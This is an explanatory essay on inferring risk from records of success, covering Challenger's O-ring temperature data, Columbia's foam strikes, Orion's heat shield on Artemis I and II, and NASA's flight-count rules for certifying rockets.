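On the evening before the launch, the engineers and managers debating the cold looked at a graph of earlier flights with damage to the field joints. It showed each flight's joint temperature at launch and number of damaged rings. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), describes the points as forming a U. Flight 51-C, at 53°F, had the most damaged rings, but 61-A had two at 75°F. The meeting concluded that the record held no evidence of a temperature effect. Cherry, who reprints the paper's introduction in *Challenger*, asks whether people would have read the graph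 correctly if 61-A had had one damaged ring instead of two.

The graph had only seven points because its makers left out the flights without damage, which they thought held no information about the effect of temperature. But to work out how often damage occurs at a given temperature, one must count the flights both with and without damage at that temperature.

*An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, restored the missing flights. It counts erosion, blow-by and excessive heating in the field joints. It gives 20 flights at 66°F or above, but the table leaves out one of these, STS-4, whose boosters sank.

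| Joint temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or colder | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or warmer | 19 | 3 |

All 16 undamaged flights launched at 66°F or warmer, and the four colder flights were all damaged. If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights were randomly distributed among the 23, the chance that they would include all four colder flights is about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 66°F cutoff was chosen after looking at the data.

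The result also depends on leaving out the nozzle joints, which often burned in warm weather. If damage to any ring is counted, all four cold flights still had some, but so did 10 of the 19 warm ones. That pattern would arise by chance about 1 time in 9. It was reasonable to look at the field joints separately, though, because engineers trusted the secondary rings in those joints less.

Leak-check pressure does not explain the link between cold and field-joint damage, although all four cold flights took place after NASA raised the field-joint pressure to 200 psi. Among the 15 flights checked at 200 psi, all four cold ones had field-joint damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. The rate among warm flights had been similar before the change, when one of eight had damage. Much of the apparent effect of pressure on the field joints may therefore have come from the cold. Damage to the nozzle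 joints, however, rose with pressure in warm weather too.

Four flights are too few to establish the Rogers Commission's conclusion that damage was almost a certainty below 65°F. If each cold flight had only a 47% chance of damage, all four would still have damage 5% of the time.

Thiokol's laboratory produced better evidence that cold was the cause. In tests it reported in June 1985, engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Because the engineers chose the temperatures, the results did not depend on which days NASA had happened to launch.

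### Estimating the risk at 31°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley examined what NASA could have learned about a launch at 31°F by using the flight record properly. They applied logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, to the 23 flights. One version used the number of damaged rings on each flight, and another used only whether any ring was damaged. Both showed a temperature effect. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

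The 24 safe flights are consistent with these figures. If every flight had had a 2% risk of failure, the chance of 24 flights without a failure would still have been about 62%.

The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, from a 1988 review of shuttle safety, includes a similar calculation, meant only as an illustration, that breaks the failure of one field joint into four steps.

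- Hot gas erodes the primary ring. At 200 psi, the fitted formula for the probability p at a temperature of t°F is ln(p/(1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t, which gives 95% at 31°F.
- Gas blows past the eroded ring. This had happened to 7 of 24 eroded primary rings, or 29%.
- The gas erodes the secondary ring. This had happened in 2 of 7 such cases, or 29%.
- The eroded secondary ring fails. No flight had ever seen this, so the calculation leaves its probability as an unknown, A.

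Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a failure probability of 0.079 × A for one joint. With six field joints, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.079A)^6. This is about 11% if A is 25%, and about 22% if A is 50%, which is one way to read Boisjoly's "jump ball". If A is 100%, meaning the secondary ring is certain to fail, it is 39%.

No secondary ring had failed, so an engineer could not estimate A, the most important number in the calculation, from the safe flights and had to rely on tests and knowledge of the joint.

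The estimates also rely on extrapolation, since no shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F. The National Research Council gives a 90% interval of 50% to 100% for the probability of primary erosion at 31°F, and says that extrapolating this far adds considerable uncertainty. With A fixed at 25%, its interval for the probability of losing at least one field joint is 1.0% to 11.8%. Allowing for uncertainty about A would make that interval much wider.

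Even these intervals are valid only if the formula has the right shape. Curves of different shapes can fit the flights between 53°F and 81°F about equally well but give different predictions at 31°F. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, uses the shuttle as an example. He argues that analysts who pick the best-fitting model and treat it as correct usually understate their uncertainty. In another example, ten models of the oil price, all run on the same scenario, implied a 1986 price of between $27 and $51 a barrel. The actual price was about $13. Draper's remedy is to average over several plausible models, weighting each by how well the data and prior knowledge support it.

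These criticisms weaken the 13% figure more than they weaken the case against launching. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch needed only a reason to think that the risk at 31°F was higher than on earlier flights, not its exact value. The undamaged flights and the laboratory tests both provided such a reason.

### What success does to the next flight

In Russian roulette, if the cylinder is respun before each shot, surviving one shot changes neither the risk of the next nor what the player should believe about it. In other cases, a success can be evidence that the risk is low, as when the gun might be empty, and people are then right to become more confident. A success can also change how people behave in ways that make the next attempt more dangerous.

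Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that NASA's successes did this kind of harm. Repeated success and gradual familiarity changed what decision-makers believed about the chance of future success. Engineers and managers had different responsibilities and partly conflicting goals, and as each group tried to learn from experience, together they kept adjusting the system. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning, and argue that it makes success less likely and continues until something serious fails.

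The 1,375-second limit on the turbine blades and the proposal to cut the software tests fit this account. The leak check fits less well, because NASA raised the test pressure to make the joints safer, not to save money.

If fine-tuning does raise the risk, the flights are not equally risky, and the rule of three gives too low a limit for the next one. Suppose, for example, that the risk of disaster starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles after every fourth flight. The chance of 24 clean flights is then about 78%, almost the same as with a constant risk of 1 in 100. But the risk on the 25th flight is 6.4%, about 1 in 16.

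## Columbia and the foam strikes

NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger and then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. On the next launch, on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit Columbia's left wing. When Columbia came back through the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. Foam had come off the tank on most earlier flights, and NASA by then treated the foam loss as a repair problem, although the Rogers Commission had criticised the same reasoning about the booster seals nearly 17 years earlier.

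### The requirement and the record

The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen at −297°F and −423°F. Without foam insulation, ice would have formed on the tank and could have broken off and hit the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew. The foam could also break off, so NASA's original specification allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank, apart from slight wear from heating. The designers therefore assumed that only tiny pieces would ever strike the orbiter's heat shield. They required the shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US penny dropped from one foot.

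The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that debris had damaged the orbiter on every flight. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA replaced more than 300 of the tiles that covered most of the orbiter. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known what debris the tank would shed.

The shuttle flew 113 missions through Columbia's last, and cameras recorded the tank on 79 of them. The pictures showed foam loss on 65 missions, showed none on eight, and were unclear on six. The Board inferred foam loss on the latter 14 missions, and on the 34 without pictures, from dents in the orbiters' tiles. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents, 31 of them more than an inch across.

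The largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, two hand-shaped wedges of foam where struts joined the orbiter's nose to the tank. The Board confirmed seven losses, all from the left ramp. (Shuttle missions did not fly in numerical order, so STS-107, Columbia's last, came after STS-113.)

| Flight | Date | Foam missing from the left ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the matter |
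| STS-32R | January 1990 | Part of a patch up to 28 inches across | Made vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Accepted the risk |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Ordered a study, but flew again before it was due |
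| STS-107 | January 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia's wing | Judged it no danger during the flight |

Only 72 missions had pictures good enough to show whether the left ramp had lost foam, and seven of them showed a loss, a known rate of about 1 in 10. Five of the seven losses were on Columbia. The Board attributed this mainly to camera coverage, since it had pictures of the ramps from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but only 14 of Discovery's 30. Coverage explains much of the pattern but perhaps not all of it, because among flights with pictures, Columbia had five losses in 26 and the other orbiters two in 47, a split that chance would produce about 1 time in 20.

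### How a hazard became a maintenance job

NASA classified a serious problem on a flight as an "in-flight anomaly", which it had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. After STS-7, managers closed the foam anomaly once workers had repaired the tiles. The paperwork did not mention any fix to the foam.

The worst debris damage to a shuttle before Columbia came in December 1988 on STS-27R, the second flight after Challenger. Material from a booster's nose cap, not foam, left 707 dents in the orbiter Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium antenna plate, and the commander, Robert Gibson, later told the Board that the heat might otherwise have burned through. NASA told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm, and it changed the nose-cap material after the flight. Fourteen years later, managers declined to have Columbia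 inspected in orbit after the foam strike.

By 1990 NASA called foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected the work needed between flights. In 1992 it launched STS-45 before closing the foam anomaly from the previous flight. The shuttle returned with two gouges in a carbon panel on the front edge of its right wing, the same kind of part that failed on Columbia. NASA closed the case as unexplained but listed orbital debris as the most likely cause.

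After STS-50, two NASA offices added to the confusion by giving the foam conflicting labels. One called it an "accepted risk", meaning a known threat that NASA had decided to tolerate, and the other called it "no safety-of-flight issue", meaning that there was no threat to the crew. In 1993 NASA called foam damage on two flights "in-family", or within its experience. In 1997 it found the damage on STS-87, which included 109 dents over an inch across, to be outside its experience. After several flights with thinner or vented foam, managers closed that anomaly because shedding was down to an "acceptable level". The Board noted that this was only the level of earlier flights.

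Vaughan, who worked on the investigation, had already described this drift at NASA as the normalization of deviance. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, she says the drift over foam began before the first launch, because NASA had planned and budgeted for tile repairs as routine maintenance. She adds that worried engineers wrote a series of memos about the booster seals but none about the foam.

### The case for flying after STS-112

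The foam from STS-112 gouged a hole about four inches wide and three inches deep in insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly. Managers instead asked the tank's engineers to find the cause, which let flights continue without an answer. The managers set the deadline after the next launch, then postponed it until after STS-107.

Schedule pressure played a part. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the space station, by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

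At the review before the next flight, the tank's manager presented a slide arguing that it was safe to fly because foam had caused no dangerous damage to the orbiter in 112 flights, including three with known ramp losses. The manager also claimed, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed, and added that another loss was no more or less likely than before. The Board observed that this last point could equally have meant that a loss was just as likely as before. It concluded that managers, "with no engineering analysis", had "used past success as a justification for future flights".

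After 112 flights without dangerous foam damage, the formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.6% per flight, or 1 in 38, on the chance of such damage. That is a high limit for a vehicle with a crew, and it doesn't show how dangerous a large piece of foam is once it has come off. Only flights that lost foam from the ramp are evidence about that. The three on the slide are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 63% per loss, and the six before Columbia's last flight that the Board eventually confirmed are compatible with one as high as 39%. Even those six were not alike, because the danger depended on where the foam hit.

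NASA's safety office also told the review that there was a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area again, based on the 61 flights since the last ramp loss it knew of. The Board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". The calculation treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so. One loss in 122 ramps, two on each of 61 flights, is 0.8%, which would account for the 99%. Counting only left ramps would have doubled the rate. The calculation also left out two losses during those flights that nobody had noticed, and three more from before the count began. The Board's own rate of 1 in 10 is more than ten times NASA's.

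### The impact test

Columbia's managers learned of the strike on the second day of the flight. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a computer model whose limits they did not understand. The Board found that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for the task (finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now). A few days after the accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that had hit the wing. He discounted the foam strike as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

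In July 2003, investigators tested the idea at a laboratory in Texas by using a gas gun to fire a 1.67-pound block of foam at a carbon panel from a shuttle wing. The block hit at about 530 miles per hour and broke a hole roughly 16 inches across. It carried about 15,000 foot-pounds of energy, more than two million times what the heat shield was originally required to withstand.

A single shot was enough to refute the managers' position that foam could not do serious harm, because it made a hole in a carbon panel. More flights with foam hitting tiles could not have settled whether foam would break a panel. The test could not show how often foam would hit a panel at that speed, which still had to come from the pictures and from calculations of the foam's path. But NASA could have run such a test before the accident, since it had known from 1983 that the ramps could shed large pieces.

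### An estimate made before the accident

In 1988 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, began to study the shuttle's tiles, which had not yet caused a disaster. She told Stanford News that she expected NASA "to work to death on the cause of the previous disaster", so she looked for a possible cause of the next one. She and her student Paul Fischbeck analysed the tiles using data from the first 33 flights.

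No shuttle had been lost because of its tiles, but by the zero-failure bound, that record showed only that the risk of such a loss was below about 9% per flight. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck instead divided an accident into four steps and estimated the probability of each.

- A tile comes off, because debris hits it or because its glue is weak.
- The gap makes neighbouring tiles come off.
- Heat burns through the aluminium skin below.
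- The burn-through destroys something the orbiter cannot fly without, such as its hydraulic lines.

Each step had its own evidence, such as maps of debris hits, the temperature at which aluminium melts and tiles that maintenance workers had found badly glued. Together these gave a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, with debris accounting for around 40%. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk, so inspectors could start with those. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell recalls that the report, which NASA received in December 1990, also warned about the foam on the tank.

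NASA later thought the estimate too high, because several flights had passed without a lost tile. A contractor redid the analysis using the number of tiles lost in flight instead of the number badly glued. Because only one had come off in 68 flights, the estimated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. The flights without a loss had been weak evidence of safety. If the single loss fell within the study's 33 flights, as the date of STS-27R implies, an unchanged rate would still have produced no loss in the next 35 about a third of the time. Badly glued tiles were more common than lost ones, so counting them gave a better measure of the danger before any tile came off.

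The estimate did not predict Columbia's accident. Paté-Cornell writes that she had generally not looked at the carbon panels. A risk model, like a flight record, can therefore miss the part that fails. NASA used her map to set inspection priorities and raised the pay of tile technicians, but it did not give crews a way to repair the heat shield in orbit. By 2003 NASA had lost the report, and it asked her for a copy the day after the accident.

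### The risk in hindsight

After the last shuttle flights, NASA used its risk model and what engineers had learned over three decades of flying to recalculate the risk of losing the crew and vehicle at key points since the first launch (Hamlin, 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). Published figures from this work put the risk at about 1 in 10 on the early flights and about 1 in 90 at the end.

The shuttle's risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, then dropped in steps, mostly after the accidents had exposed its main causes. It could also rise, for instance when NASA gave up safety margin to improve performance.

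Before Challenger, management estimated the risk at 1 in 100,000, about 10,000 times lower than the reconstructed risk of about 1 in 10. The working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also about ten times too low. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 8%, so NASA would have been lucky to get that far. Similar optimism returned later. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the Board's report, quotes a NASA official who testified in September 2001 that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk "by more than a factor of five". The 87 safe flights between the two accidents are compatible with a risk of up to 3.4%, or about 1 in 30.

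Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. With so few losses, the 95% interval for the average risk per flight runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. If management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

The match between the reconstruction and the actual losses is weaker evidence for the reconstruction than it looks, because the accidents taught the modellers which failures to include. The model also leaves out any danger that nobody has recognised. Even so, the average loss rate of 1 in 68 over 135 flights hides large differences in risk between them. Using that rate for every flight would have understated the danger to the early crews and probably overstated it for the last ones.

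### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested whether people learn from near misses. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or had a problem that only chance kept from ruining it. People rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and much better in both cases than after a failure.

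In a second experiment, students ran a simulated Mars rover day by day, with payoffs that depended on how they did. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on wheel failures, but told only one group that the rover had driven through earlier storms without harm. The students then faced a 95% chance of a severe storm, and driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking a wheel. Three quarters of the group that knew about the earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

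The first group might have been reasoning correctly. If the 40% was a rough estimate, past escapes were some evidence that it was too high. With a 40% risk, three storms would pass without damage 22% of the time, so three escapes are about 4.6 times as likely if the storms are harmless. But when asked, both groups still put the risk at 40%. The earlier escapes had made that risk feel more acceptable without lowering the first group's estimate of it.

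In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) later found a way to reduce the effect, using experiments about hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People took more risks after a near miss when they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. STS-27R could be seen either way, since only an antenna plate that happened to be there protected the orbiter's skin under the missing tile.

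These later experiments extended the result to other hazards and to people with different levels of expertise, but two of the three researchers had run the original study. No independent team appears to have directly replicated it. The choices were also hypothetical or had small stakes, so it is uncertain how large the effect is among engineers who must consider their careers and crews.

BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study, led by Brigham Young University business professor Peter Madsen, of anomalies in two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. The study found that NASA was less likely to report near misses when it emphasized safety less relative to its other goals. A fall in reported near misses could therefore mean that people had stopped looking for them.

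## Orion's heat shield after Artemis I

In late 2022 NASA sent Orion, its new capsule for carrying astronauts, around the Moon and back without a crew. The mission, Artemis I, ended with a safe splashdown, but the heat shield had lost chunks of material in more than 100 places, which NASA's models and tests had not predicted. NASA then had to decide how much the safe return showed about the risk to the next crew. It had faced a similar question when space shuttles returned safely after being hit by foam, before a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia.

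### From honeycomb to blocks

Orion enters the atmosphere at nearly 25,000 miles per hour when it returns from the Moon, and its surface reaches nearly 5,000°F. Its heat shield is 16.5 feet across and made of Avcoat, a material that carries heat away as it chars and gradually wears off. The Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, but in a honeycomb of more than 360,000 small cells (Scientific American, *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*). Orion also had a honeycomb shield on its first test flight, in 2014 (*AVCOAT Density Characterization for Orion Multi-Purpose Crew Vehicle*).

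Lockheed Martin, which leads the shield's development, then replaced the honeycomb with fewer than 200 large blocks. According to the space writer Leonard David, the company says this saved money and cut the time needed to apply the Avcoat to a quarter of what it had been. The change also made the older flights weaker evidence about the new shield, much as the Titan rocket's record was weak evidence about the shuttle's booster joints.

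NASA therefore relied heavily on ground tests. Shortly before the capsule came home, NASA reported that its engineers had run more than 1,000 tests in arc jets, which blast samples with very hot, fast-moving gas.

### What inspectors found

In May 2024, the NASA Office of Inspector General published photographs and an assessment of the damage in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit*. Engineers had expected the shield's charred layer to wear away smoothly, but it cracked and broke off in fragments, leaving a trail of debris behind the capsule. The auditors warned that a shield that behaved this way might not protect a crew on a later flight. They found no sign that debris had hit the capsule, but the pieces were large and numerous enough that they could have made a parachute fail.

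Three of the four bolts that join the capsule to its service module, which supplies power and propulsion, had also melted more than expected. NASA's model of the melting contained an error. With the correct information, it predicted more melting than Orion's design could tolerate. If a bolt melts too far, hot gas can get behind the shield and break up the vehicle. For the next flight, NASA made small changes to the bolts and added heat-resistant material around them.

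Artemis I met all four of its main objectives despite these faults. One flight without a loss is almost no evidence of safety, since the zero-failure bound rules out only failure rates above 95%.

The NASA Office of Inspector General recommended that NASA make sure it understood the root cause of the char loss before launching a crew, and NASA agreed. At the time, engineers could make Avcoat shed char on the ground but could not reproduce exactly what had happened in flight. Senior leaders admitted that they might never find a definitive cause.

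### Why the blocks cracked

By October 2024, engineers had conclusively identified the cause of the damage to Orion's heat shield and reproduced it in an arc jet, according to Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official quoted by SpaceNews.

That December, NASA attributed the damage to Orion's skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere, slows down, uses its lift to rise out again, and then makes its final descent. This lets it reach a more distant splashdown site. Between the two dips, the outside of the shield heated more slowly, but heat kept building up inside the Avcoat, which gives off gas when hot. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure rose until the charred layer cracked and pieces came off.

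The earlier ground tests had missed this because they were too severe. At high heating rates, Avcoat quickly forms a porous char that lets the gas escape. The gentler heating in flight still produced gas but formed char more slowly. Avcoat's success in the harsher tests therefore did not show that it would survive milder heating, though engineers often make that inference.

The best evidence for this explanation came from the damaged shield itself. Some areas happened to be permeable, as NASA had known before launch, and none of them cracked or lost char, although they went through the same flight as the areas that did. Engineers then upgraded an arc jet to reproduce the milder heating and tested a block with one permeable and one non-permeable section, which supported the same conclusion. In all, they examined about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 tests. An independent review team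 agreed with their account of the cause. It was led by Paul Hill, who had been lead flight director for the shuttle's return to flight after Columbia.

### Keeping the shield and changing the path

NASA had already built the shield for Artemis II, the program's first crewed flight, from the same kind of blocks. According to Estado de Minas' *Após retorno a 2.200 °C, escudo térmico da Orion passa por análise* (2026), making a new one would have delayed the mission by at least 18 months. NASA kept the shield and changed the re-entry.

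The new path shortened the maximum distance Orion could fly between atmospheric entry and splashdown, from 2,300 to about 1,700 nautical miles, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026). The shield would spend less time in the temperature range that had caused the cracking, but would have to withstand greater stress during that time.

A new shield with more permeable blocks would have addressed the cause more directly, but it would have been untested in flight. The Inspector General had warned that either a new shield or a new reentry path could introduce new failures, and that a new path might worsen the loss of char.

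### The case against flying

The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former NASA research scientist and astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. NASA let him read some of the technical documents for one day before a meeting on 8 January 2026. He says NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told him at the meeting that the decision to fly was final. Camarda's *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) describes the meeting and his objections.

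Camarda agrees that trapped gas helped break the shield, but he denies that NASA could predict how much would come off next time. NASA's main tool, the Crack Indicator Tool, estimated when a crack might start. It was calibrated on flat samples four to six inches wide, and it could not calculate how a crack would grow or when a chunk would break away from a curved shield 16.5 feet across. The permeability of Avcoat also varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within a single block, which made the gas pressure very hard to calculate. Camarda compares the tool to a pre-Challenger model of booster-seal erosion that left out the bending of the joint. Running such a model many times with different inputs, as NASA did, does not add the missing physics.

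He also disputed that the skip was the main cause. He cited a chart from an internal NASA report showing that 40% to 45% of the medium and large chunks came off in the first four minutes, during the first dip. If so, he argued, changing the path would do little. He added that the Artemis II shield was even less permeable than the one on Artemis I.

He also says the damage was less surprising than NASA suggested. By his account, Apollo's engineers chose a honeycomb because they knew solid blocks would crack, and engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center filed a dissent when the programme switched to blocks. He says an arc jet test in 2019 caused cracking and the loss of chunks, and the programme dismissed the result. NASA redacted almost all of the independent team's report, so outsiders have had little way to check these claims.

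Camarda wanted NASA to test the new path without a crew first. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed but that, in his personal judgement, the shield had between a 1 in 5 and a 1 in 50 chance of failing. Even 1 in 50 is a higher risk than the roughly 1 in 90 that NASA estimated for all dangers combined on the last shuttle flights.

### The case for flying

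NASA needed good reason to think that the new path would reduce the damage and that the capsule could survive the remaining damage, without having to predict where each chunk would break off. The comparison between permeable and non-permeable Avcoat supported the first point. Artemis I supported the second, because the cabin had stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit while the shield lost material in over 100 places.

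That second argument is weaker than it looks because, like the "safety factor of three" for the booster seals, it treats one case as the worst possible. Camarda made this objection, writing that a breach could have occurred, depending on the size, location and timing of the loss. NASA had some evidence that did not depend on the shield staying intact. At the January meeting, engineers presented a torch test to show that the structure underneath the shield offered some protection if the shield failed locally. Camarda dismissed the test as a desperate last resort, but it addressed the danger that his criticism of the model raised.

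Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, judged the risk acceptable and supported the flight. KEYT also quotes him calling the shield "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts.

Feynman's condition required NASA to put an upper limit on how bad the next case could be. By January 2026, NASA understood the cracking of the char far better than it had ever understood the burning of the booster seals. It had varied the suspected cause in a laboratory and seen the damage appear and disappear. Its estimate of the most material that could come off was less secure because it depended on a disputed model and on one flight that the capsule had survived, so NASA was still inferring safety partly from survival.

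### What came back from Artemis II

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 carrying Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen, and splashed down off San Diego on 10 April. Wiseman said that he and Glover had seen perhaps "two moments of a touch of char loss" during re-entry, ArcaMax reports. An early photograph seemed to show a chunk missing from the heat shield, but according to Gizmodo, a clearer picture from the Navy divers confirmed that no material was unexpectedly missing there.

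NASA (2026) reported within weeks that char loss was much smaller than on Artemis I, in both the number and size of the pieces. In October, it published a count of nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said that cracking and char loss had fallen by a factor of ten. OKDIARIO's *Del 103 al 9* (2026) describes a September conference paper in which Ferguson and 28 co-authors attribute the improvement to a path without the skip.

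### How much the outcome proves

The crew's safe return is weak evidence in the dispute over risk. If the chance of a shield failure was 1 in 50, as in Pope's lower estimate, the crew had a 98% chance of avoiding one. If it was 1 in 5, they had an 80% chance. Someone who thought these two figures equally likely before launch should now be about 55% confident in the lower one. Two safe returns with this kind of shield are by themselves compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

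The nine spots are much stronger evidence, because the two sides had expected different results. If the new path had made little difference, as Camarda argued, the shield should have lost char in roughly 100 places. If the path had prevented all the later loss but none of the loss in the first dip, there should still have been 41 to 46 spots, assuming his 40% to 45% applies to the number of spots. If he was right that the second shield was less permeable, it should have fared worse than the first on the same path, which makes the drop to nine more impressive.

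This comparison rests on only one flight of each kind, and nobody knows how much two such shields would differ on the same path. The spots on one shield also share a cause, so they are not 103 independent trials. Still, NASA's explanation had implied that less time in the damaging range would mean less cracking, and the result matched.

The count also does not show that NASA could predict the loss of a large chunk. NASA says that the shield performed in line with its predictions, but its October account gives no predicted number of spots to compare with the nine. Aircraft filmed the re-entry, and the footage should show when pieces came off, which would help test Camarda's argument about the first dip. Since August, engineers have also been sampling and X-raying the shield, which could reveal cracks that did not reach the surface.

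None of this evidence existed when NASA decided to put a crew aboard. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses are a reason to judge the decision by what NASA knew in January 2026. An uncrewed flight on the new path could have produced the same count of nine spots without risking anyone, but it would have used up a capsule and a rocket and delayed the programme further. Whether an uncrewed flight was worth the hardware and the delay depended on how much risk to four astronauts NASA should accept, which the condition of the shield afterwards cannot settle.

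NASA has fitted more uniform and permeable blocks to the shield for Artemis III, planned for 2027, but that mission will go only to low Earth orbit. A capsule returning from the Moon travels about 40% faster than one returning from the space station, so it has to shed about twice as much energy per pound. The first return from the Moon with the new blocks is planned for Artemis IV in 2028, with a crew aboard.

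## Rockets that qualify by flight count

NASA put a crew behind Orion's heat shield after one flight and a long investigation. For commercial rockets that launch its uncrewed spacecraft, NASA decides in advance how many successful flights it requires and which flights count. SpaceX's Falcon 9 qualified under these rules. It has since flown often enough to show how much we can learn about the next failure from a long record of success.

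### Three categories of risk

NASA (2008) set the rules in a directive numbered NPD 8610.7D, which it last renewed in May 2023 and which runs until May 2028. The directive covers only uncrewed payloads, so NASA has separate rules for rockets that carry astronauts. The three categories, as given in NASA's *Rocket Risk Classification* (2023), are:

- Category 1, high risk: a new rocket with little or no flight history.
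- Category 2, medium risk: a rocket with a limited history of successful flights, representing a "demonstrated reliability" of 89%.
- Category 3, low risk: a rocket with a longer history, representing a demonstrated reliability of 95%.

NASA can fly payloads it can tolerate losing on riskier rockets, which lets a new company build a flight record without endangering an expensive spacecraft.

To certify a rocket, NASA also examines its design, its testing, and how the company manages its work and risks. The more NASA checks, the fewer flights it requires. SpaceNews reported that a Category 3 rocket needs 3 to 14 successful launches, depending on how many extra audits and reviews NASA carries out.

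### What 14 straight successes demonstrate

A demonstrated reliability means little without a second number, the confidence. Engineers say that n straight successes demonstrate a reliability R at confidence C when

R^n = 1 − C.

The zero-failure bound can be calculated for any confidence level, and NASA's figures of 95% reliability after 14 straight successes and 89% after six both fit a confidence of about 50%. If a rocket succeeds 95% of the time, its chance of 14 successes in a row is 0.95^14, or 49%, so 14 successes demonstrate 95% reliability with only 51% confidence. Six successes demonstrate 89% reliability with about 50% confidence, since 0.89^6 is 50%.

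At that confidence, a rocket that just meets the standard has an even chance of passing, and a worse one will sometimes pass too. The table gives the chance that a rocket succeeds on every required flight. The middle column is for a separate seven-flight rule that NASA applied to Falcon 9 before it carried astronauts.

| True reliability | 3 flights | 7 flights | 14 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 21% | 4% |
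| 90% | 73% | 48% | 23% |
| 95% | 86% | 70% | 49% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 87% |

Requiring 14 successes in a row would screen out most rockets that fail one time in five, but nearly a quarter of those that fail one time in ten would pass. At the 95% confidence used for the rule of three, 14 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. To demonstrate 95% reliability at 95% confidence, a rocket would need 59 successes in a row.

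The 51% also differs from the probability that the rocket is at least 95% reliable, which is 54% after 14 successes if, like Laplace, we start by treating every reliability as equally likely. An assessor who had studied the design and found it sound would start with a higher opinion of the rocket and so end with a higher probability.

The likelihood ratio roughly indicates how good NASA's reviews must be to replace the missing flights. Fourteen straight successes are 3.8 times as probable for a 99% reliable rocket as for a 90% reliable one, while three successes are only 1.3 times as probable. For three flights plus reviews to be as informative as fourteen flights, the reviewers' findings would have to favour the better rocket by nearly 3 to 1. A careful design review could plausibly do that, although nobody can calculate its ratio as they can for a count of flights.

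### Which flights count

NASA counts only flights of a common configuration, meaning rockets built and flown in essentially the same way. Without that condition, a company could qualify a new design on the successes of an old one. The shuttle's 24 flights mixed configurations in this way, because NASA changed the pressure of the booster leak check partway through.

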